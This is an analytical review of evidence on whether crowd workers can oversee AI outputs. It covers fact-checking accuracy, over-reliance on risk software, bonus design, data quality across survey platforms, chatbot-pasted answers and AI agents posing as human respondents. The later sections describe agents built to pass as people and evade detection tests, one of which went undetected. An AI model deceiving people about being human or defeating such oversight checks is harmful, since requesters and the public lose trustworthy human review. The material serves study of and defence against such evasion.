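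The wording of a request can sway the people who judge it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared harm ratings for dangerous requests that had the same meaning but different wording, and found differences of up to 100 points. The raters seem to have reacted to how alarming a request sounded. People without technical training may also be unable to tell whether an answer about nuclear reactors or computer security would help someone do harm, a problem that adding more lay raters would not fix.

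Crowds seem better suited to finding everyday stereotypes and insults, but the choice of people matters more there. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models' writing in several languages, recruited 247 people through Prolific. They all lived in the United Kingdom and took part in English, and 89.9% were white. A group like this may recognise a stereotype about British pensioners and miss one that is familiar only in Korea or Brazil. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), most of the practitioners interviewed trusted human judgment more than a model's, but they had no agreed standards for choosing the people.

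Some researchers have therefore gone directly to the groups concerned. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who face a derogatory label for having studied there, tested models for that prejudice. *DisaBench* (2026) held five workshops in which more than 100 people with disabilities, covering all the major types, helped decide what should count as harm before anyone rated answers. A requester could look for such people on a platform that records the relevant characteristics, but written instructions would not give other workers the same experience.

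## Experiments on crowd accuracy and on deference to AI advice

Requesters often want to know whether ordinary crowd workers can replace specialists. Researchers have tested this by giving both groups the same material and comparing their answers. Other experiments also show people an AI system's recommendation and measure whether they correct the recommendation when it is wrong.

### Fact-checking

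Facebook's software flags news articles that may be false, but professional fact-checkers cannot check them all. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers judge 207 articles from a set of flagged or widely shared articles supplied by Facebook. Each worker read only the headline and opening of 20 articles, and half of the workers also saw each article's publisher. The workers answered seven questions about each article's accuracy, and the researchers averaged the answers into one rating. Three professional fact-checkers also researched and rated all 207 articles.

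The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They could call an article true, misleading or false, or say that they couldn't tell. All three chose the same answer for 49% of the articles, and for 9% they gave three different answers. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62. When workers knew the publisher, the average rating of eight of them, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 workers, the correlation was 0.66.

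A small crowd seems to match a professional on these figures, partly because the comparison is biased in the crowd's favour. The 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, while the crowd's figures are correlations with the average of three fact-checkers, which is steadier than any one person's opinion. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the others at 0.62, the correlation with their average would be about 0.72, which is higher than even 22 workers achieved.

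Allen and colleagues also turned the ratings of 26 workers into verdicts of "true" or "not true". These matched the fact-checkers' verdicts 82.6% of the time for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and 74.2% for the rest. A platform that labelled articles this way would therefore mislabel about one in six of the articles on which the fact-checkers agreed. The researchers suggest instead using the ratings to show doubtful articles to fewer people, which does less damage when the crowd is wrong.

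Workers who knew more about politics or did better on a test of reflective thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. Choosing only such people roughly halved the number of workers needed to agree with the fact-checkers as much as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, but it did not significantly improve a crowd of 26. Each rating took about 36 seconds, so ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article. At Prolific's minimum pay and its fee for companies, they would now cost about $1.13.

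Soprano's thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2023) describes a harder task, first reported in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020). Workers had to judge how true a politician's statement was and find a web page to support their answer. The experiment used 120 American statements, which the fact-checking site PolitiFact had graded on six levels from "Pants on Fire" to "True", and 60 Australian ones, which the broadcaster ABC's fact-checkers had graded on three. About 600 workers in the United States took part. For each statement, ten workers gave a rating on a three-level scale, ten others on a six-level scale and another ten on a scale from 0 to 100.

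The workers had trouble telling neighbouring grades apart. Their average ratings for "Pants on Fire" statements were similar to those for "False" ones. Even between the two ends of PolitiFact's scale, only four of six statistical tests found a significant difference. For the Australian statements, all six tests found a significant difference between false and true, although the American workers presumably knew less about the subject. Each grade contained only 20 statements, so the tests could easily have missed modest differences. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) summarises the same experiment more favourably, reporting that workers and experts agreed well after researchers merged neighbouring grades.

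Requesters would therefore do better to ask for coarse ratings than fine-grained ones. The 0-to-100 scale also had a higher failure rate, with 22% of workers who started failing the quality checks, compared with 12% on the three-level scale.

In this kind of experiment, workers who can search the web may find the experts' verdicts and copy them. According to *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), about 73% of the workers in one earlier study used PolitiFact's website. Copied verdicts match the experts' but don't show a requester how a worker would handle a new claim. The experiment in Soprano's thesis avoided this problem by making workers use a search engine that left out the sites with the answers.

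### Machine-written text

Crowds have done worse at recognizing text written by language models. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, showed 780 Mechanical Turk workers stories, news articles and recipes and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Workers were right about 58% of the time when the machine was OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was GPT-3, released in 2020. The researchers then tried three quick ways of training people to spot GPT-3's writing, and the best raised accuracy to only 55%.

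In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked English teachers and Mechanical Turk workers to rate stories written by people and by a machine for qualities such as grammar and coherence. The teachers rated the human stories higher, but the workers' ratings did not distinguish them from the machine's, even when the researchers admitted only workers with strong records. Workers told the two apart better when they saw a human story beside the machine's. A requester reviewing a chatbot could likewise put a good reference answer next to each output.

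Many workers in Clark and colleagues' study explained their guesses by pointing to spelling, grammar or style. These are reasonable clues to careless human writing, but a language model can write a smooth sentence that contains a false date or has a character speak after dying. To find such mistakes, workers must follow the content closely or look something up, and they have little reason to do either when they see no surface errors. Newer models leave even fewer of these clues. Training a model on people's approval can make the problem worse because it rewards answers that convince reviewers, whether or not they are correct.

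### Medical images and videos

Washington (2024), in *A Perspective on Crowdsourcing and Human-in-the-Loop Workflows in Precision Health*, reviews attempts to use crowds to diagnose illness. The results vary widely:

| Task | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grade eye damage from diabetes | Mechanical Turk workers | Classified about 81% of images correctly but failed to judge severity |
| Spot signs of glaucoma, an eye disease | Crowd workers | Flagged 80–89% of diseased eyes but cleared fewer than half of the healthy ones |
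| Find malaria in blood samples | Players of an online game | 99% accuracy |
| Identify cancer in images | Nearly 100,000 volunteers | Rated a cancerous image above a healthy one about 95% of the time |
| Detect autism in home videos | Untrained annotators, whose answers went into a model | Over 90% on several measures |

In the glaucoma task, a figure in the eighties makes the workers look more reliable than they were. At their error rates, they would flag over half of a clinic's patients, and if the disease were rare, most of those flagged would be healthy.

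Washington finds that crowds do best when the task is fairly simple and people can learn it quickly. A malaria parasite is visible in the image, so a player who has seen enough examples can recognise it. Judging the severity of eye damage requires some knowledge of the range of cases, which a page of instructions can't easily supply. Judging whether a headline is true is harder still, because the evidence is not in the headline. Workers who read only the headline have to rely on whether it sounds plausible and who published it. When fact-checkers themselves disagree, there may be no single answer for a crowd to match.

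Workers in Washington's own autism studies lacked the expertise to diagnose a child, so they answered questions about what the child did in a video, and a model turned their answers into a diagnosis. For the statue photograph, the online shop could similarly ask workers whether the figure is a living person or made of stone, and have its software apply the nudity policy.

Washington's group also tried to protect the children's privacy. Software can blur a face or reduce a body to a moving stick figure while leaving the behaviour visible. Where that would remove too much, researchers can instead vet and train a few workers and have them use a secure computer system. Washington reports that workers welcomed this because it suggested steadier work, though it also makes them more like employees than a crowd.

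In these medical studies, people examined the images and videos without seeing an AI system's diagnosis, so the results cannot show whether they would have corrected a wrong one.

### Whether people correct a wrong recommendation

US courts use software called risk assessments to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. The judge makes the decision and is supposed to disregard the software when it is wrong. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people can do this. They built a risk assessment similar to those in use from the records of 47,141 released defendants, and recruited 554 Mechanical Turk workers.

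Each worker read short profiles of 25 real defendants, which gave their age, race, gender, alleged offence and criminal record. The worker estimated the chance, in steps of 10%, that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Some workers also saw the software's estimate. The courts had released all these defendants, so the researchers knew whether each one had missed court or been arrested again.

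They scored every estimate with the formula

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. An estimate of 50% earns 0.75 either way. An estimate of 10% earns 0.99 if the defendant causes no trouble and 0.19 otherwise.

Workers who saw only a defendant's profile scored 0.756 on average, and those who also saw the software's estimate scored 0.786. The software alone scored 0.807, so workers lost part of the benefit of its advice by changing it. They departed from the software's estimate 59% of the time, and only 24% of them outperformed it over their 25 defendants. More confident workers tended to do worse.

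Green and Chen followed this with a larger experiment later in 2019, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In it, 1,156 participants judged 40 defendants each, and 732 judged whether 40 borrowers each would repay their loans. The researchers varied how participants saw the software's estimate. The last row of the table gives the score of an imaginary participant who answers 30% every time, calculated from how many of the defendants and borrowers in the experiment went on to fail.

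| What participants saw | Score for defendants | Score for loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and software's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The same, then the real outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Profile first; after answering, the software's estimate and a chance to revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| *Software alone* | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| *Answering 30% every time* | 0.781 | 0.806 |

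Answering 30% every time is more accurate than the predictions of participants who had both the profile and the software's estimate, and the software is only slightly more accurate than that constant answer. The participants' main mistake was to act as if they could tell whether a particular person would turn up in court, which nobody can tell from a short profile.

Telling people the real outcomes made this worse. An outcome is always yes or no, and after seeing the first one, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%. Asking people to answer before they saw the software's estimate worked best. Their first answers were already better than those of people who never saw any estimates, so they had apparently learned from earlier estimates. Filling in the software's estimate as the default answer made no significant difference, and neither did explaining which facts had raised or lowered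 the estimate.

For oversight, the more important result is that people did not rely on the software more when it was right. Green and Chen checked this for five ways of showing the estimate in both settings. Participants followed better estimates more closely in only one of the ten combinations, and followed worse estimates more closely in three. They relied too much on bad estimates, which is known as over-reliance, and too little on good ones, so telling them to be more sceptical would not have helped.

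Language models also write fluently, which can make wrong answers more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. People relied more on the model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Unlike a risk score, sources give a reviewer something to check.

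Green and Chen's experiments are better evidence about reviews of predictions than about reviews of outputs that people can verify for themselves. A worker can tell that the label "nudity" is wrong by looking at the photograph and seeing a statue, but has nothing comparable to look at when the output is "40% risk".

The experiments also compared individuals with the software, whereas a requester would usually combine several answers. Green and Chen cite an earlier study by Dressel and Farid, which found that Mechanical Turk workers were about as accurate as COMPAS, a risk assessment many courts use, but only after the researchers pooled the workers' answers.

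### Differences by race

In the first experiment, the software's influence on people's estimates differed for Black and white defendants. Green and Chen measured how far the software's estimate moved people from the one they would otherwise have given. If people estimate 30% without the software, the software's estimate is 40%, and people who see it estimate 35%, its influence is 0.5. When the software's estimate was lower than people's own, its influence was about the same for both groups. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. In the example, people would raise their estimate from 30% to about 37% for a Black defendant and about 35% for a white one.

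Participants also raised the software's estimates for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants, and lowered them for 29% and 37% respectively. Much of this difference arose because participants raised estimates for defendants with more previous arrests or convictions, which the software had already taken into account. Black defendants in the records had more of these on average.

The effects were small for any one defendant. When the software's estimate was higher, seeing it raised people's estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. This difference was statistically significant when the researchers counted every answer separately, but not when they compared averages for each defendant. In the second experiment, racial differences appeared again, regardless of how the estimate was presented. They were smallest when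 people answered before seeing the estimate, which reduced the racial gap in the estimate's influence from 0.38 to 0.07.

Not all research on Mechanical Turk has found this pattern. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) notes that race did not affect people's judgments in Dressel and Farid's study. But that study and Green and Chen's measured different things, since Green and Chen tested how people respond to software. A requester whose workers review decisions about people should compare the workers' corrections across groups, because review can make a fair recommendation unfair.

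### What the pay rewards

Participants in these experiments work for money, so how researchers pay them may affect what they do. Green and Chen paid each person $2 plus a bonus of up to $2, in proportion to their score. The formula is designed so that people earn the most, on average, by giving their honest estimate, but it pays very little for extra effort. In the first experiment, a participant who raised their score from the average without the software to the software's own score would have earned about ten cents more over all 25 defendants. Participants earned an average of $20 an hour, so ten cents was about 18 seconds' pay.

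*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which crowd workers made decisions with help from an AI system. Most researchers did not explain how they decided what to pay the workers. Fifty-two of the studies mentioned a bonus, usually for accuracy, and eight did not mention pay. Only 12 discussed how pay might have affected their results, and those that tested this had different results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance. Another found that raising the amount at stake, within a small range, did not change how much people trusted a model. These findings may both be correct, since the studies used different tasks and measured different things.

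The gap makes experiments on over-reliance difficult to interpret. People may accept a wrong recommendation because they can't tell that it is wrong, or because checking it isn't worth their time. Better instructions might help in the first case and better pay in the second, but few of these studies can separate the two causes.

A bonus for accuracy can even encourage over-reliance. Suppose a worker reviews 100 outputs, of which 95 are correct, and earns two cents for each correct verdict. Accepting everything without looking earns $1.90, only 10 cents less than finding all five errors. In practice, the requester can pay such bonuses only on gold questions. If it spread the $2 over 20 gold questions and made half of them wrong outputs, accepting everything would earn $1, and finding all the errors would earn another $1. But workers who meet many planted errors may start to see errors where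 there are none.

Kaur and colleagues considered a similar bonus for a study of trip planning, which would have rewarded people for being right when the AI system was wrong. They decided against it because it would have changed how much people relied on the system, which the study was meant to measure. A company that wants its reviewers to catch errors is trying to change that reliance, so it has no such reason to avoid the bonus.

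Rewarding accuracy can also be a mistake when people distrust the standard used to measure it. Allen and colleagues paid their workers a flat $2.25, with no bonus for agreeing with the fact-checkers, because some Americans think fact-checkers are biased and could have said the same of a crowd paid to imitate them.

### Judges and child-protection teams

Green and Chen raise a strong objection to using their results to predict what happens in court. Judges have training, more information and a reputation to protect, so they may treat software quite differently from crowd workers, who lose nothing when a defendant wrongly stays in jail. The objection is weaker when the results are used to predict how crowd workers would perform as reviewers, since the experiments studied crowd workers. Even then, workers in a live system might take more care if they knew that their answers had consequences.

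Evidence from real courts suggests that judges often ignore risk assessment software. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment. The software recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but according to research that Green and Chen cite, judges' use of such releases rose only slightly, to 35% of defendants, and then fell back. In a survey, fewer than 10% of judges thought such software could predict risk better than they could. Professionals can also be overconfident in their own judgment, and in this case that was probably a larger problem than over-reliance on the software.

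The evidence on race is mixed. One study of Kentucky found that the software had no effect on racial disparities, while another, which Green and Chen cite in their second paper, found that it increased them. In Broward County, Florida, judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones when a score moved them into a higher risk category, which resembles what the crowd workers did.

Predicting risk is only part of a judge's job. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) points out that many government decisions have to balance risk against other goals, such as a defendant's liberty. Software that improves people's predictions could make their decisions worse if it leads them to think too much about risk.

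A field experiment can avoid this difficulty by measuring what happens to the people concerned. *Better Together?* (2025) describes one in which child-protection teams had a risk score for some children and not for others. The score was a software estimate of how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. Teams wrote down the details of a case before checking for a score, much as participants in Green and Chen's most successful condition considered the profile first. The researchers then compared the harm to children in the two groups.

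Among children with lower risk scores, having the software available reduced racial disparities in harm. Green and Chen had found the opposite effect on disparities among their participants. But unlike crowd workers, the teams were professionals, discussed cases together, and knew things about a family that the software did not. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered, so a company could not expect the same result from crowd workers just by showing them the score last.

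## Measurements of answer quality, bots and AI use on the platforms

Experiments with crowd workers assume that a person read and answered each question. On a microtask platform, a worker may instead click through without reading, or paste the question into a chatbot and submit its reply. The respondent may also be an AI agent respondent, which is software built on a language model that completes a task while posing as a person. Requesters need to know which problem they have, because better pay or a shorter task might help with careless people but would not help with software.

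Most of the measurements come from researchers who use the platforms for surveys. They wanted to know whether they could trust people's answers about themselves, not how well people check an AI system's outputs.

### Careless people and false accounts

Concern about Mechanical Turk's answers grew in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Many researchers blamed bots, which then meant simple scripts that filled in forms without understanding them. In 2022, Webb and Tangney concluded that humans had given fewer than 3% of the responses to a questionnaire they ran on Mechanical Turk. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Justin Sulik, a researcher in Munich, objected that they had skipped basic quality filters and treated a failed attention check as the sign of a bot. Attention checks are questions with an obvious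 correct answer, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", and people fail them too.

Between 2018 and 2023, Leib Litman and colleagues ran studies to find out who was using accounts with bad records. They showed the account holders pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal. The account holders used the Indian names 96% of the time. The researchers also interviewed suspicious respondents on video, and found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Litman concluded that the supposed bots were people in other countries, often with weak English, who wanted to earn money. He co-founded CloudResearch, a company that sells protection against such accounts, but the video interviews are strong evidence that the respondents were people. The studies looked only at accounts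 already known for bad answers, so they don't show how common such accounts were.

Workers who gave bad answers could keep a good approval rating even when requesters noticed, because academic researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, however poor the answers (*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, 2026).

### What a usable answer costs

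Carelessness affects which platform is cheapest. The cost per usable answer is

total cost ÷ number of usable answers

If the online shop buys 1,000 answers at 10 cents each and can use 400 of them, each usable answer costs 25 cents. If it pays 16 cents each on another platform and can use 800 of 1,000, each usable answer costs 20 cents.

Companies have an interest in how such comparisons turn out. Peer and colleagues, some of whom had ties to Prolific, including its chief executive, found the best data on Prolific. CloudResearch replied that they had switched off many of its quality filters, and they ran a second study with the filters on. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, recount this dispute and report a comparison of their own, which no platform paid for. They gave the same survey, which took about eight minutes, to roughly 500 people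 from each source:

| | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk with CloudResearch's filters | Prolific | Qualtrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $575 | $625 | $640 | $2,500 |
| Cost per answer | $1.15 | $1.24 | $1.29 | $4.35 |
| Usable share | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% |
| Cost per usable answer | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 |

One person's completed survey cost 14 cents more on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk, but each usable survey cost less than half as much on Prolific. Prolific would have remained cheaper per usable survey at any price up to $2.96 per completed survey.

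The gap depends on what counts as usable. Douglas and colleagues required people to pass at least four of five attention checks, take at least three minutes, say at the end that their own answers were good, and have a location that no other respondent shared. Nearly half of the Mechanical Turk workers failed the location rule, though two honest people in the same town might share a location. On a simpler test, 52% of people on Mechanical Turk and 83% on Prolific could say which of three short videos they had just watched. If that were the only requirement, a usable answer would have cost $2.20 on Mechanical Turk and $1.55 on Prolific.

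CloudResearch's filtered sample also came from Mechanical Turk, and it did almost as well as Prolific's. Mechanical Turk therefore had plenty of good workers, but requesters who relied on Amazon's own tools had trouble separating them from the rest. Douglas and colleagues admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and 100 completed tasks.

A newer and larger comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Prolific funded it, and its lead author, Andrew Gordon, works there. Respondents from direct panels such as Prolific gave better answers on nearly every measure than those from aggregators, which draw people from many sources. *Online panels in social science research* (2019) describes how market-research panels get some of their participants by paying competitors for access to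 theirs. A requester may therefore not know where a respondent came from. Qualtrics, for example, did not tell Douglas and colleagues which platforms it had used.

In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), puts the cost of a good respondent in this comparison at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on the other kind, "at a 90% quality threshold", but does not explain the threshold. A high threshold makes usable answers scarce and raises the cost fastest where good answers were already rare. The direction of the result agrees with Douglas and colleagues, but the size of the gap comes from a company that sells the cheaper option.

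These calculations assume that the requester can tell which answers to throw away. A shop reviewing photographs with no known correct answers often can't, so careless answers are counted in the vote. Suppose careful workers are right 90% of the time and careless ones guess between two options. If 68% of workers are careful, the share for Prolific in the table, a majority of three is right 87% of the time. If 26% are careful, the share for Mechanical Turk, it is right 65% of the time, and the shop would need nearly 30 votes on each photograph to reach 87%. The strict rules used to calculate both shares probably excluded some careful people.

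### Answers pasted in from a chatbot

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on one Mechanical Turk task had used a language model. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites this estimate but points out that the task was not typical of survey research. Workers had to summarise a text, which is slow for a person and easy for a chatbot.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) describes how the group gave the same kind of task to 161 people on Prolific a few weeks later. To detect AI use, the group trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT's release and on summaries written by language models. The classifier's results suggested that about a third of the new summaries were AI-written. This estimate is more believable because it flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had pasted text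 and only 9% of the others, even though the classifier had no information about pasting.

They then tested ways of preventing AI use on 720 more people. With no precautions, an estimated 27.6% used AI. This fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked people not to use a language model and showed them the text as an image so that they could not copy it. Asking people to write "in your own words" made no clear difference. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable. Of the 31 people caught by the strictest detection rules, only 11 admitted it.

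The summaries that the classifier flagged for AI use kept 40% of the important terms from the original, compared with 31% for the rest, but they were also more alike. Directly asking people not to use AI slightly reduced the share of terms they kept. A requester who only wants a good summary might therefore accept AI help, but one paying for several independent opinions would not get them.

Other evidence suggests that AI use in written answers is common. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) used language models to detect AI-written answers in seven surveys. The best detector flagged an average of 6% of answers in the four surveys from 2021, which must have been false alarms, and 31% in the three from 2023 and 2024. Two other models wrongly flagged over 40% of the 2021 answers, so a requester who used either one to reject work would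 have rejected many honest workers.

Pasting alone is a weak sign of AI use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Based on Veselovsky and colleagues' figures, only about half of such people would have submitted AI-written text. The main study blocked pasting and added other checks, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

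Xu and Malkin compared Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They recruited 250 people in the United States for a survey about drones and privacy, in five groups of about 50. They counted anyone who repeatedly copied questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted to using AI, as a suspected AI user. On the basic version of the survey, 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk were suspected AI users.

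The groups were small, so the 8% on Prolific is only four people, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The range for Mechanical Turk is about 71% to 92%, so chance cannot explain the difference between the platforms. But 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. A few organised groups may have given many of the answers, in which case another week's sample could have looked different. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used AI.

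Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk. Suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of people now gave useless replies, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. On Prolific, they asked one group not to use AI, and suspected use fell from four people to none, which could be due to chance.

The survey included a multiple-choice question to check whether people had understood an explanation. Only 67% of the suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else, even though three leading chatbots all got it right. Xu and Malkin think that the suspected AI users used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves without paying attention. If so, workers who submit AI-written text may also be careless in the answers they give without AI. This matters especially for review tasks, where workers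 usually choose from a few options.

Researchers who run crowdsourced studies are unsure how to handle AI-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. More than half of the 44 had removed such answers, while 14% had kept at least some with no special treatment. Many relied on unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use, but the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were, if anything, slower than others. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in the survey. People worried about the problem were probably more likely to take part, so 44% is not a reliable estimate for researchers in general.

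### Software posing as people

In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that an AI agent could complete a survey and pass as a person. The agent avoided detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood argues in his abstract, which the DC Sociological Society reprinted in *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

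Westwood sent his own AI agent to his own survey. This proved that an agent could take a survey, but not that anyone was using one to make money on Prolific or Mechanical Turk. Litman compared the difference to that between taking money from a piggy bank and taking it from a bank vault.

Gordon and colleagues used a detector built by Prolific to look for AI agents in the 5,200-respondent study. It flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged respondents gave inconsistent answers and showed poor understanding of the questions. Three real AI agents that the researchers had take the survey did better than humans on nearly every measure, so the researchers concluded that most of the flagged respondents on Mechanical Turk were older scripted bots. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform were several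 times larger than the effect of agents or AI-assisted answers.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, made a separate estimate with tests they had designed themselves. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people who took the survey in person, and to several AI agents. Some tests were useless because nearly everyone passed, including the agents. Others were misleading because more than 16% of the real people failed. That left five tests that people rarely failed and agents often did. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms:

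| Where respondents came from | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

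Prolific's 6% is 12 people, too few to distinguish its rate from the in-person group's. Mechanical Turk had far too many failures for them all to be false alarms, but some of the participants who failed were probably people rather than agents. Most of the failures were on the typing test, which a person can also fail by pasting in answers. This may explain why the Mechanical Turk figure is so much higher than Gordon and colleagues' 11–16%, since their detector looks for signs of automation.

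Respondents who failed a test also changed the survey's results. The average rating of how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

Most of the agents failed at least one of the five tests every time, including those that independent experts had built to avoid detection without knowing what the tests were. One agent, whose designer knew all five tests, went undetected. Zhang and colleagues think such agents are unlikely to be common, because this one cost $6.23 a run and the survey paid $1. That reasoning holds for people who want to earn money from surveys, but a seller who wanted a shop's reviewers to approve a banned product might pay that much.

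Some commercial agents also refuse to complete surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three of them to complete the drone survey. Google's Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude completed some versions, but refused in all 30 attempts when the survey included a request for answers from real people. Agents that finished the survey usually said they were AI when asked. Requesters can add a request for human answers and a question about whether the respondent is AI with almost no effort, though these will not stop somebody determined to cheat.

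### The dispute over Prolific's detector

Gordon and colleagues' low figures depend on a detector that belongs to Prolific, which stands to gain from them. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Westwood declined an invitation to work on the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said that nobody outside the company could verify the results, because it had not given other researchers access to the detector. Two authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The others are academics, who said that Prolific had not paid them for their work.

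*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports Prolific's own test of the detector. Five agents each completed a survey 25 times, and 125 Prolific participants with excellent records also completed it. Prolific had built one of the agents to avoid detection. The detector made no mistakes. Ordinary attention checks caught 32% of the agents' attempts and wrongly flagged 14% of the people. A set of visual illusions caught every agent but also flagged 29% of the people. If one respondent in 100 were an agent, about 97 of every 100 respondents who failed the illusions would be human.

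Even with no false alarms among about 125 people, the detector's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%. The detector caught five agents, but it might miss one built differently. The people in the test were Prolific's own participants, whose good records made it likely, but not certain, that they were human. Zhang and colleagues' in-person group is a firmer basis for comparison.

The paper gives a reasonable reply to part of this. If the detector were catching modern agents, the flagged answers should have been good, but they were bad. This reply covers only the flagged answers, though. A capable agent that the detector missed would have given good answers and been counted as a high-quality human.

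In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), including Gordon, argue that an agent that passes one survey would still need an account on the platform, a believable history and behaviour that did not stand out across many studies. They accuse Westwood of conflating this much harder task with completing a single survey, or with a person getting help with an answer. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can verify his main result. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply.

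Each side correctly objects that the other's claims have to be taken on trust. There are good reasons not to publish a working agent or the details of a detector, but an independent group could test both in private. Until one does, Zhang and colleagues' study is better evidence, because they published their materials and data. It supports Prolific's claim that few agents take part there. The results are less reassuring for several other platforms, where 9–20% of respondents failed a test, though we can't tell from the study how many of those respondents were people.

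Even a correct result may not last. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting "a couple of months in advance".

### How far the results apply to review tasks

Reviewing AI outputs is a common use of crowds. Of the 100 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had collected written answers, 58 had done so to evaluate a model's outputs. But the measurements of workers' AI use come almost entirely from tasks with written answers. A worker who judges a photograph may only have to click a button, and asking a chatbot would take longer than looking. Using a chatbot is much more tempting when the worker has to judge a long answer about tax law. Nobody has compared how often workers on different platforms use a model to make such judgments.

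If workers answer with a chatbot, the requester pays for human review but unknowingly gets a model's opinion, which is worse than choosing a model judge deliberately. Combining answers does not help if the workers all consult the same chatbot. With five workers on each output, three who use it are enough to decide the vote. If 8% of workers used it, the chatbot would decide fewer than one vote in 200. If a third did, it would decide about 21% of votes, and at 84% it would decide nearly all of them. Researchers found these rates of use in written answers, so the calculations illustrate the risk but do not predict what would happen in a review.

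The detection methods may not carry over to oversight tasks either, because a single click leaves no text to examine and no typing to measure. Asking workers for a short written reason would provide both, but workers could paste in an AI-written one. Prolific launched its detector in February 2026 for surveys built in Qualtrics, so a company that reviews outputs with other software would need to ask whether the detector works with it.

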